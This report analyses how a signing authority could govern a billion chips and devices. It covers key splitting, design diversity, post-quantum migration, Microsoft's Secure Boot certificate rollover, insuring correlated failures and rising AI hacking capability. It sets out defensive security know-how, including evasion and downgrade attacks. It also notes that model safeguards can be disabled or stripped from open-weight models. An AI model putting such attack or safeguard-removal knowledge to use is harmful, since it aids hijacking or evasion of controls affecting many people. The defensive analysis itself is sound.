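Nobody can check the 0.1% figure by waiting, because such an event would happen only once in a thousand years on average. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that experiments cannot confirm that software versions fail independently when failures are extremely rare. An assessor should therefore treat 1 in 100,000 as the best case and look for shared weaknesses directly.

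If the shares never change, a thief can also steal one this year and two more later. The chance of losing three within ten years is then 0.75%, even if the thefts are independent. The holders can cut that to about 0.01% by jointly choosing a new formula with the same *f*(0) every year and erasing their old shares. The public key stays the same, so a leaked share need not force a revocation, even on devices with a fused key.

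An attacker who could calculate the private key from the public one wouldn't need any of the holders' shares. Petrie mentions that a device could instead require separate signatures from several parties. Each party could then use a different algorithm, but the device would have to store several public keys.

Splitting the key doesn't prevent misuse if the holders automatically sign whatever a central server sends them, so each holder should check requests against its own register of devices.

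### Ten designs instead of one

Now suppose the authority splits the example fleet equally between ten independent designs, each with a 1% chance of breaking in a given year. The chance that all ten break in the same year is 1 in 10^20. But the chance that at least one breaks is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

An average of 10 million devices a year are exposed whether the fleet uses one design or ten. A single design carries a 1% chance each year of losing the whole fleet, while ten designs lead to smaller but more frequent losses. A country could be in serious trouble long before every device failed, but the chance of losing three or more of the ten designs in one year is only about 1 in 8,800.

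Diversity protects well against a hijacker who wants to disable every device. But an evader may need only 10,000 chips of any one design, so an evader is almost ten times as likely to succeed with ten designs as with one. Browsers have the same problem because they trust many certificate authorities, and an attacker needs to compromise only one.

The effect reverses if every device contains all ten designs and needs permission from each of them. An evader must then defeat all ten, while a hijacker can stop the device by making any one of them refuse. If each design has a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that lets evaders in, and a separate 1% chance of a flaw that lets an attacker stop it, the results are:

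| Arrangement | Chance that an evader can use some devices | Chance that a hijacker can stop the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One design | 1% | 1% |
| Ten designs, each in a tenth of the devices | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| Ten designs in every device, all required | 1 in 10^20 | 9.6% |

A 0.1% chance of a flaw common to all ten designs would raise both tiny figures to about 0.1%. The designer must still decide whether evasion or hijack would do more harm. Evasion is probably worse for smuggled AI chips, and hijack is almost certainly worse for phones and cars.

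### Keys, circuits, suppliers and governments

An authority could divide trust in several ways, with these effects on the four failures:

| Arrangement | Reduces | Worsens |
|---|---|---|
| A different key for each batch | The scale of hijack, loss of authority and forced revocation | Evasion |
| Several circuit designs in every chip | Evasion and forced revocation | Hijack and loss of authority |
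| Competing suppliers | The scale of hijack and forced revocation | Evasion |
| Several governments, any one of which can approve | Loss of authority and forced revocation | Evasion and hijack |
| Several governments, all of which must approve | Evasion and hijack | Loss of authority and forced revocation |

If each batch of devices has its own key, as with the 100 shutdown keys suggested earlier, a stolen key works on only one batch. But if each of 100 keys has a 0.1% yearly chance of theft, there is a 9.5% chance each year that thieves will steal at least one, and evaders would then look for chips from that batch. The authority should mix batches within each hospital or power company, so that losing one key doesn't stop everything there.

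Petrie suggests mixing different kinds of security block within each chip. Some would use different signature algorithms, some would share a secret key with the authority, and some would use no cryptography. A block without cryptography stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take about a year.

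If someone breaks one algorithm, the other blocks still enforce the rules, so the authority doesn't have to revoke anything in a hurry. But losing the secrets for any one kind of block would stop every chip. The authority would also have to keep copies of the secrets stored in the last two kinds of block, as RSA did with its token seeds, and anyone who stole the copies could forge licences for those blocks.

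**Competing suppliers.** Buying from several chipmakers limits how many devices one company's mistake can affect, if the companies don't use the same parts. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the AI chip industry depends heavily on a few companies, including Nvidia for design, TSMC for manufacturing and ASML for the machines that make chips. Two competing designs might therefore come from the same factory. Competition can also reward weak enforcement, because customers who want to evade the rules will prefer the supplier whose chips make evasion easiest. The authority should set a minimum standard and be ready to ban a supplier that fails it.

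If any one of several governments can license a chip, a fire or a war in one country won't stop the devices, but smugglers will go to the most lenient or corrupt government. If all of them must approve, as in Buterin's scheme, one government can stop every device by refusing to sign. Giving each government control of the devices in its own territory works like separate batch keys, except that owners can move devices across borders.

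The authority can avoid choosing between these extremes by using a separate key, with its own threshold, for each kind of order. With five governments, licences might need two signatures. On the earlier figures, there would be a 1 in 33,000 chance that nobody could issue licences at a given moment, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the licensing key was stolen. Shutdown commands might need four signatures, which would cut the yearly chance of theft to 1 in 20 million if the governments are independent. The governments would be unable to order a shutdown about 2% of the time, but the order can wait a day for most smuggled chips.

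## Replacing keys and algorithms fixed in silicon

Splitting a signing key between five governments does not protect it from someone who can calculate it from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could do this to any RSA or elliptic-curve key, and every governed device contains the public key the attacker would need. No such computer exists yet, but a chip designed today may still be in use when one is built.

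### What Shor's algorithm does

Peter Shor published the method in 1994. It finds the length of a repeating pattern, which is enough to break both kinds of key.

In the toy RSA key from earlier, *N* is 55. The attacker starts with 2 and repeatedly doubles it, keeping only the remainder after division by 55. This gives 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9, 18 and so on, until the 20th number is 1 and the sequence repeats. Halfway through, the tenth number is 34. Its neighbours, 33 and 35, share the factors 11 and 5 with 55, and those are the secret primes. If the halfway number is useless, the attacker starts again with a number other than 2.

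For a 2,048-bit key, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow. A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Shor's algorithm calculates the remainders for all these values together, then makes them interfere so that a measurement will probably reveal the pattern's length.

An elliptic-curve public key is *Q* = *d*·*G*, where *d* is the private key and *G* is a publicly known point on the curve. The sum *a*·*G* + *b*·*Q* stays the same if *a* rises by *d* and *b* falls by 1. A quantum computer could find *d* from this repetition, so Estonia's change to elliptic curves didn't protect its cards against quantum computers.

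Encryption is already at risk, because an eavesdropper can record messages now and decrypt them years later. Recording a signature doesn't help a forger, since it contains no secret to decrypt. But an attacker who calculates the private key can sign new orders for as long as any device accepts them. One calculation would be enough to hijack a billion devices if they still had the old key. The attacker would gain nothing if the authority had replaced the key on every device, even just the day before.

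Fusing only the key's fingerprint into the chip would not hide the public key, because signed firmware usually comes with the full key so that the device can check the signature.

### The machine an attacker would need

Physical qubits have frequent errors, so engineers combine many of them into one more reliable logical qubit. Researchers estimate the computing resources an attack would need from the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time.

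*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under a million, using a design that needs 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates.

Elliptic-curve keys are shorter and easier to break this way. Google's *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) puts a 256-bit curve at 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, about a seventieth as many as Gidney's RSA attack. In the same month, Madelyn Cain and colleagues argued in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) that a machine built from trapped atoms could be much smaller. Heffernan (2026), in *Quantum Computing in November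 2026*, an article that also promotes one company's quantum-safe software, lists three more estimates from the autumn:

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | Up to about 10 days |
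| IonQ, September 2026 | 256-bit curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Iceberg Quantum, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 72,000 | 3.7 days |
| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |

The lowest figures are the most open to doubt. Iceberg published its estimate on its website without a paper, and Alice & Bob's estimate assumes a type of qubit that nobody has built. The trapped-atom paper's nine authors all own shares in a company developing such machines, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin’s cryptography*.

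Current quantum computers are far smaller. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120. On a benchmark that combines size and reliability, Helios scored 1,504, while factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would require a score of about 250 million.

However, the resources needed for the attacks are falling without any new hardware. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that more than 100 people in an open challenge cut the resource score of one step of the elliptic-curve attack by 86% in about two months. The circuit was not a full attack and left out error correction, according to the paper reporting the result. In October, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude Mythos 5 had designed a circuit for the same step with 17 times fewer gates than the smallest earlier design, but 12% more qubits.

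A fixed root of trust is also an easier target than a Bitcoin payment, because a fused key stays the same for years, while a thief has about ten minutes to divert a payment before the network confirms it. An attacker could therefore use one of the smaller, slower machines and wait 25.7 days for it to break the key.

### Official deadlines

NIST's plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), would discourage 2,048-bit RSA signatures after 2030 and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. Regenscheid (2026), one of its authors, presented the same dates in March. The plan was still a draft in August 2026, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page.

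A presidential order of June 2026 set an earlier deadline for the most important US government systems. They must use quantum-safe methods for agreeing encryption keys by 31 December 2030 and quantum-safe signatures by 31 December 2031. The order (Federal Register, 2026) also calls for a rule requiring contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030.

The order leaves out national security systems, which follow the NSA's rules. New purchases for those systems must support the NSA's chosen algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Encryption Consulting. Firmware signing must use only those algorithms by 2030, and most other applications must do so by 2033. Stern (2026) presented the NSA's list in March and expected no major revisions during the transition.

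A private authority governing phones and cars could ignore all these dates, but it would struggle to justify a later one.

### When a new chip is already late

Suppose a chip takes *D* years to design and *S* years pass between the first sale and the retirement of the last chip. If a capable quantum computer is *Q* years away, a chip with a fixed RSA or elliptic-curve root is already late when

*D* + *S* > *Q*

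If design takes three years, an AI chip that is sold for two years and used for three has *D* + *S* = 3 + 5 = 8. A car chip might easily have an *S* of 15, the age of Microsoft's 2011 certificates when they expired, for a total of 18.

Nobody knows *Q*. Heffernan reports a Global Risk Institute survey of 26 experts that put the chance of a machine that can break RSA-2048 in a day at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. On those odds, the car chip is more likely than not to be late. The AI chip has a better chance of being out of use in time, unless its maker keeps selling the design. If someone built a capable machine by the end of 2029, both chips would already be late when they went on sale. An intelligence agency with such a machine might also keep it secret, so the authority can't safely wait for an announcement.

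If devices can accept a new key and algorithm, their working life matters less, but the authority has to start the replacement early enough to reach every device before the attack becomes possible. Microsoft's experience helps show how long that takes.

### Choosing a replacement

The main candidates, in versions suitable for a long-lived root, compare as follows:

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Main danger |
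|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 (in use now) | 256 bytes | 256 bytes | Quantum computers |
| ECDSA with P-384 (in use now) | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | Quantum computers |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | A breakthrough in fairly new mathematics |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | Slow signing and large signatures |
| LMS, about a million signatures | 48 bytes | 1,140 bytes | Using a one-time key twice |
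| XMSS, about a million signatures | 52 bytes | 1,732 bytes | Using a one-time key twice |

ML-DSA resembles the Schnorr signature described earlier, but replaces single numbers with long lists of small numbers and adds noise to the public key. Nobody knows an efficient way to remove the noise, even with a quantum computer. ML-DSA is the general-purpose choice, and the authority for the hypothetical billion-device fleet could use it for licences. Splitting an ML-DSA key between several holders is harder than splitting a Schnorr key, because the signer has to discard signing attempts that would leak information about the key.

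The other three schemes rely only on a hash function H that nobody can reverse. LMS and XMSS build their signatures from one-time keys. As a toy example, suppose the message is a digit from 0 to 9. The signer picks secrets *a* and *b* and publishes H^9(*a*) and H^9(*b*), the results of applying H nine times to each secret.

To sign 3, the signer reveals H^3(*a*) and H^6(*b*). Anyone can apply H six more times to the first value and three more times to the second, then compare the results with the published values. A forger who wants to sign 5 can get H^5(*a*) from H^3(*a*), but also needs H^4(*b*) and can't work backwards from H^6(*b*).

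If the signer now uses the same secrets to sign 7, the signature reveals H^7(*a*) and H^2(*b*). The forger can then start from H^3(*a*) and H^2(*b*) and sign 4, 5 or 6.

LMS combines about a million one-time keys in a Merkle tree, like the ones in certificate logs, and puts the root of the tree in the public key. Each signature contains 26 hashes for the message, 20 hashes to prove that the one-time key belongs to the tree, and 36 bytes of other data. Each hash is 24 bytes, so a signature is 46 × 24 + 36 = 1,140 bytes.

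At 1,650 licences a second, the example fleet would use up a million one-time LMS keys in under 11 minutes. The same keys would last about 2,900 years if they signed one firmware update a day. LMS therefore suits firmware but not licences, and the NSA lists LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware.

The signer must never lose track of which one-time keys it has used. Restoring last month's backup could make it reuse a month's worth of keys, and two modules with copies of the same key could both use one-time key number 500. The authority can avoid both problems by giving each site its own range of one-time keys and never restoring an old record.

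SLH-DSA does not require such a record, but its signatures are much larger. In April 2026 NIST proposed additional versions for keys that sign only a limited number of messages. The NSA has not approved SLH-DSA for national security systems.

Larger signatures would also make the offline licences described earlier too big for a QR code. Five witness signatures in ML-DSA-87 would take up about 23 kB, and the largest QR code holds less than 3 kB. The owner of an offline machine would need a cable or a memory stick instead.

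### Letting a fixed root change

NIST (2025) defines cryptographic agility as the ability to replace and adapt algorithms while preserving security and keeping systems running. A designer can build this into a chip in several ways, but each gives attackers a new target.

A chip can have several fused key slots, so that the authority can cancel one key and move to the next. A spare slot would have let MSI abandon its leaked Boot Guard keys. But a thief who has stolen one key could use the cancel command to remove the genuine keys and leave only the stolen one. If slots are left empty for future keys, an attacker who gets to a device first could fill them. And if every slot holds an RSA key, one quantum computer can break them all, so at least one spare should use a different algorithm, and the chip should already contain the code to verify its signatures.

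With a hybrid signature, each order carries two signatures, such as ECDSA and ML-DSA, and the device checks that both are valid. A forger must break both algorithms, which protects against an unexpected flaw in the newer one. But if the authority lost either key, it could no longer sign valid orders.

During a changeover, devices must require both the ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures. If they accept either one so that old updates still work, an attacker with a quantum computer could leave out the ML-DSA signature and send an order with only a forged ECDSA one. This is a downgrade attack, which forces a device back to the weaker algorithm. Once a device has changed over, it has to refuse the old form permanently, and a fuse should record that refusal so that nobody can reset it.

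The designer could also fuse in the fingerprint of an LMS key used only to approve changes to the other keys. Those keys could then be stored in rewritable memory, and the LMS key could stay in a vault almost all the time. The chip needs very little code to check LMS signatures, and monthly changes for 50 years would use only 600 of the LMS key's million one-time keys. But whoever controlled the LMS key could replace all the others. An attacker could also resend an old, genuine list of keys that includes the broken one, so the chip needs a counter to reject lists older than the last one it accepted.

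For a new chip, this last design is probably best, with ML-DSA for everyday orders. It still depends on devices receiving the change.

### Microsoft's 2011 certificates

In 2026 Microsoft had to replace a shared root of trust on existing computers. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) explains that all Windows devices had carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot was introduced. The certificate that authorizes changes to a PC's lists of permitted and forbidden software expired on 24 June 2026, the one for other companies' start-up software on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own boot loader on 19 October.

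Microsoft had created replacements in 2023. A PC needs four steps to be fully protected:

1. It adds the 2023 certificates to its firmware.
2. It installs a boot manager, the program that starts Windows, signed under a new certificate.
3. It puts the old Windows certificate on its forbidden list.
4. It records a minimum version number, so that it also rejects outdated boot managers signed under the new certificate.

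According to System Center Dudes, each step depends on the one before and can stall if the firmware isn't ready. Microsoft planned to deliver the new certificates to most PCs through ordinary monthly updates. But the PC maker's Platform Key controls who may change the lists, and some machines first needed new firmware from their makers. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026), a Microsoft director called the work "one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts across the Windows ecosystem".

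HP's April firmware updates caused start-up failures and repeated demands for disk-recovery keys on business laptops and workstations when they tried to apply the certificates, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026). HP then published a corrected version. In July, Microsoft blocked the certificate update on some PCs where it was failing, according to Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026).

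The June dates passed without mass failures. But on 8 September Microsoft was still expanding the range of PCs that could receive the certificates automatically and had not said how many PCs still lacked them, according to Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*.

The change left behind several groups:

- PCs whose firmware cannot accept the certificates and whose makers offer no repair. A Microsoft engineer said that the firmware's ability to accept them mattered, rather than the PC's age.
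- PCs with unsupported versions of Windows, unless their owners had enrolled in Microsoft's programme of extended security updates.
- PCs with Secure Boot turned off, because the update deliberately stops on them, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft reveals what happens to Windows 11 PCs* (2026).

All these computers still start, because the firmware checks whether a certificate is on the permitted or forbidden list and ignores its expiry date (five9s, 2026). According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), they also still receive ordinary Windows updates but can no longer receive new boot managers, additions to the forbidden list or fixes for flaws in the start-up process.

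The deadline caused little trouble because Secure Boot failed open. If the example fleet failed closed and 1% of its devices missed a similar change, ten million devices would stop working.

The old certificate still works on any PC that hasn't completed the third step. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access can install an old, genuine boot manager with a known flaw, and the PC will accept it. The BlackLotus malware used this kind of downgrade. Completing the third step prevents this but makes mistakes harder to undo. Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot* warns that a PC that has changed to the new boot manager will have start-up errors if it goes back to the old certificates.

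Microsoft had favourable conditions for this change. It knew the expiry dates 15 years ahead, and nobody had stolen the old keys. The replacement certificates still use RSA, so existing firmware already contained the code to check them. Switching to ML-DSA would require new firmware code in every PC, including those their makers no longer support. More machines would probably miss the change, and on those machines an attacker with a quantum computer could forge a boot manager instead of having to find an old one.

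The next deadline is stricter because PCs that miss it will lose access to Windows Update. The certificates they use to verify Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May or 19 June 2027, depending on the version of Windows. Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) reports that supported PCs can recover if someone separately downloads and installs the required update. A governed device needs a similar way to recover, because it can't fetch the repair from an update server it no longer trusts.

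## Estimating the worst loss

Insurers would struggle to cover the failure of a shared root of trust, such as a key change that went wrong on every device at once, because one cause would produce all the claims. They cover house fires and car crashes well, since these mostly happen to one customer at a time.

### Independent losses and common ones

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of losing one unit of money. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays 10 units in an average year and no more than 19 in 99.5% of years. It could collect 12 units in premiums, keep another 7 in reserve, and almost never run out.

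If a single shared cause produces all the losses, the average is still 10 units a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 units in the other. To cover that year, it needs a reserve of 988 units on top of the 12 units in premiums. If investors want 5% a year for tying up their money, that reserve costs 49 units a year, almost five times the average loss.

Adding policyholders helps only when losses are independent. With a million policyholders and independent losses, the 99.5% figure is about 10,260 units, less than 3% above the average of 10,000. If the losses share a cause, the insurer must be able to pay a million units.

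The usual safety rule can also miss a small shared risk. EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover their losses in 99.5% of years. Suppose the shared cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, and each policyholder has a separate 0.9% chance of a loss. The average loss hardly changes, and the capital needed to cover 99.5% of years falls from 19 units to 18. The insurer is slightly safer by that measure, but it now has a 0.1% chance each year of losing 1,000 units.

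*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions for insuring a risk: losses happen by chance, insurers can estimate them, they are independent of each other, the largest possible loss is limited, customers can afford the premium, and the insured person has no reason to cause the loss. The failure of a shared root clearly violates the independence condition, and probably also the conditions on estimation, maximum loss and premium.

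### How modellers build an estimate

Insurers use catastrophe models for storms and earthquakes, and have adapted them to computer failures. For the hypothetical billion-device fleet, a modeller might proceed as follows, with invented figures:

1. Map what the policyholders share. Here, every device obeys one signing key.
2. Set a frequency. The authority has a 1% chance per year of losing the key.
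3. Estimate the share affected. All the devices fail closed, so all of them stop.
4. Add recovery time and cost per day. Ten days at $10 per device per day comes to $100 billion.
5. Read off the loss for a return period. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, so here it is $100 billion. With many kinds of event, the modeller simulates perhaps 10,000 years and sorts them by total loss. The 50th worst is the 1-in-200-year loss.

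Ren and Zhang (2024), in *A novel k-generation propagation model for cyber risk*, calculate the average total loss as the expected number of events multiplied by the expected loss per event. For the fleet, that is 0.01 × $100 billion, or $1 billion a year, which is a dollar per device. The average would be the same if the fleet instead had 10,000 independent failures a year costing $100,000 each. An insurer could pay for those failures out of each year's premiums, but it would have to save the premiums for a century to pay for the loss of the key.

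### A model of cloud failure

Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, work through these steps for companies that rent their computing from cloud providers. They divide an outage into three periods:

- *T*, the number of days the service is down;
- *U*, the number of days before the customer's backup plan starts;
- *V*, the number of days the customer needs to return to normal after the service is restored.

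If a day without the service costs *a*, and a fraction *b* of that cost remains once the backup is running, the customer's loss is

*a*·(*T* + *V*/2) without a backup, or

*a*·(*U* + *b*·(*T* − *U*) + *b*·*V*/2) with one that starts in time.

*V* is halved because the daily loss falls steadily to zero during the recovery. With *a* = €2,700, *b* = 0.4, *U* = 2.1 days, and five days each for *T* and *V*, the loss is €20,250 without a backup and about €11,500 with one.

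The example has five providers and 5,000 small and medium-sized companies. A day's outage costs each company €2,300 to €3,100 on average, depending on the provider, and a fifth of the companies have no usable backup. Outages last two days on average, or five in a harsher version. In one two-day version, companies whose backup started lost €5,310 on average and the others lost €6,220. The backups helped more than this comparison suggests, because they mostly started in long outages, and the companies that used them had been cut off for twice as long as the others.

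Lopez and Nkameni then looked for the best mix of customers for an insurer. In most versions, the largest share went to the least reliable provider, whose customers each had an 81% chance of an isolated interruption each year. The insurer charges in proportion to expected losses, so frequent small failures bring in more premium and more profit. An insurer that considered only ordinary years could therefore take on thousands of customers who would all claim at once if that provider failed completely. To prevent this, Lopez and Nkameni added a penalty for the loss from a complete failure.

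They do not say how often a complete failure would happen, and consider the probability of such catastrophes "impossible to evaluate accurately". Most of their other figures are assumptions based on a 2018 report from Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. The model is therefore better for comparing arrangements than for predicting a loss.

If the 5,000 companies are spread evenly across five providers and the figures above apply to all of them, the complete failure of one provider costs about €13 million. If all 5,000 depend on one root of trust, its failure costs €66 million. Lopez and Nkameni assume that each company's backup plan works independently of the others. But the backup computers would probably trust the same root and stop too, which would raise the loss to €101 million.

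### Losses so far, and losses on paper

Real events give a rough check on such models, although the estimates of their cost vary widely. The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, and Property Claim Services, which collects data for insurers, put the insured part at about $3 billion. For CrowdStrike's faulty file, the insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses of the 500 largest US companies, leaving out Microsoft. The table compares these figures with two scenarios that Lloyd's published:

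| Event or scenario | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (large US companies only) | $5.4 billion | $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion |
| Leading cloud provider offline in the US for three to six days (2018 scenario) | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion |
| Cyberattack on the power grid in the north-eastern US (2015 scenario) | $243 billion to over $1 trillion | $21 billion to $71 billion |

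Those large companies lost at least $635 a machine, even if they owned all 8.5 million machines that CrowdStrike's file crashed. So $100 a device is not an excessive guess for a fleet that also includes phones and routers. Insurers paid for little of the damage, partly because many policies cover lost business only after a waiting period of several hours.

In 2023 Lloyd's modelled an attack on a major payments system, which it estimated would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. Worldwide premiums for cyber insurance were about $15 billion in 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate*. Covering such a loss would take more than 230 years of premiums at that rate.

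Competition does little to make insurers save for a catastrophe, because an insurer that charged extra for an event nobody has seen would lose customers to one that didn't. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that American insurers received 20% more cyber claims in 2025, while prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026.

### What insurers exclude

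Most of NotPetya's insured cost came from ordinary property policies written without malware in mind. Leung and colleagues describe how Lloyd's responded by requiring property policies to state whether they cover cyberattacks.

Insurers also tried to refuse some NotPetya claims by arguing that the attack was an act of war. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion, and in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the war exclusion in its policies didn't apply. By then Lloyd's had adopted a stricter rule. Since 31 March 2023, it has required new and renewed stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Many cyber policies also exclude losses from failures of the power grid, telephone networks and the internet itself.

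These exclusions would apply to much of the damage from a shared root. If a foreign government stole the fleet's signing key, insurers might have to pay for a shutdown of a small part of one city, but the war exclusion would probably apply to a shutdown of the whole country. If a lost key stopped the telephone network's routers, a shop unable to take card payments might have a policy that excluded network failures. The insured share of the damage could therefore shrink as the failure grew.

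Insurers might also exclude the root by name. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises them to exclude losses caused by failures at AI model suppliers, because so many customers depend on the same few. The same reasoning applies to a signing key that everyone uses.

### Investors and governments

Insurers can pass some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose some or all of their value if a defined catastrophe happens. In late 2023, the first four cyber bonds sold widely to investors raised $415 million, which would cover 0.4% of the example fleet's $100 billion loss. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect their other investments, whereas a failure of a billion devices would also push down share prices.

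The insurance company Swiss Re concludes that private companies cannot carry the risk of "extreme cyber accumulation" (Hinton, 2026). Governments are the obvious alternative. The head of India's state-owned reinsurer, GIC Re, wants insurers to form shared pools where the market offers no cover (Business Standard, *AI poses new risks, makes assessment more complex*, 2026). Trout and colleagues propose government-backed cover for AI catastrophes, along with bonds and a fund owned jointly by AI developers. They warn that direct damage of about $100 billion could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover. Trout's employer is in the AI insurance business and would benefit from a larger market, but insurers did withdraw terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

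Congress responded in 2002 by having the government share insurers' terrorism losses, up to a combined $100 billion a year. The scheme covers only attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, so a fire that destroyed the fleet's signing key would not qualify. In September 2025, after hackers forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to stop production, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company.

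A government that ran the signing authority could promise to pay for its failures, which would give it a financial reason to guard the key well. But it would have to pay when its own computers had stopped too.

### Thirty years without a failure

All these arrangements need an estimate of how often the root will fail. Suppose a similar system has run for 30 years without a total failure. Engineers can find the highest yearly chance *p* that still fits this record reasonably well by solving

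(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 9.5%. With that yearly chance, a system would still get through 30 years without a failure one time in 20. The 95% upper bound is therefore almost 10% a year. Lowering it to 1% would take almost 300 years without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% would take almost 3,000.

The usual best guesses of the yearly failure rate don't help much either. The observed rate is zero. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, which gives 1/32, or about 3%. The expected loss from the $100 billion failure is therefore zero, $3.1 billion or $9.5 billion a year, depending on the method.

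Combining the records of several systems gives more years of data, but only if the systems are alike. Near misses are informative too. As far as anyone knows, nobody exploited eMudhra's weak certificate keys during the 18 months when anyone could have guessed them. A count of disasters for that period would be zero, although the keys gave no protection.

### AI and the rate of attack

Old records also mislead if attackers have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the hacking ability of AI models by measuring or estimating how long tasks take human experts, then finding the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI reports that its estimate of the doubling time for this task length had fallen from eight months to 4.7, which means almost sixfold growth in a year instead of almost threefold. Two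 newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure how far ahead they were because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

A harder test followed in December. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

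The test was easier than a real attack because the network had automatic protection but no people watching it, one of Windows' security features was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

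AISI also called the network unusual because it had no cloud services. In that respect it resembles the isolated network a careful signing authority would build. Besides isolation, the authority would need staff watching for intruders day and night.

OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping attackers. For now, those safeguards limit what the public can do with the models. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

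Most attackers still don't need such skill. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as deceptive emails or misused accounts (reported in Hinton, 2026, *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them*). Recent state-backed attackers mostly exploited flaws defenders already knew about. AI can also help defenders find and repair flaws, so doubling AI's abilities need not double the number of successful attacks.

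An estimate should allow for a rising rate. If the fleet has a constant 1% yearly chance of failure, the chance over five years is 4.9%. If the yearly chance starts at 1% and doubles every year, the five-year chance is 28%. A rising rate also makes the historical record less useful. If only the last two of the 30 years on record resemble the future, the 95% upper bound on the yearly chance of failure rises from about 10% to 78%.

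### When payments, power and repair fail together

Company accounts leave out much of the damage even from ordinary cyberattacks. ITPro's *Duck and coverage* reports that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the company £196 million. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the whole economy at £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers. But payments, power and telephones kept working, so those businesses could order parts elsewhere, borrow money and call for help.

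If those services fail too, a model based on lost sales leaves out some of the worst effects. People may die because they cannot call an ambulance or a pharmacy cannot check a prescription. Food spoils in warehouses, and workers go without wages. Insurers can't send money through a payment system that has stopped. Lost sales can also overstate some of the damage, since many people will delay a purchase such as a sofa by a month rather than cancel it.

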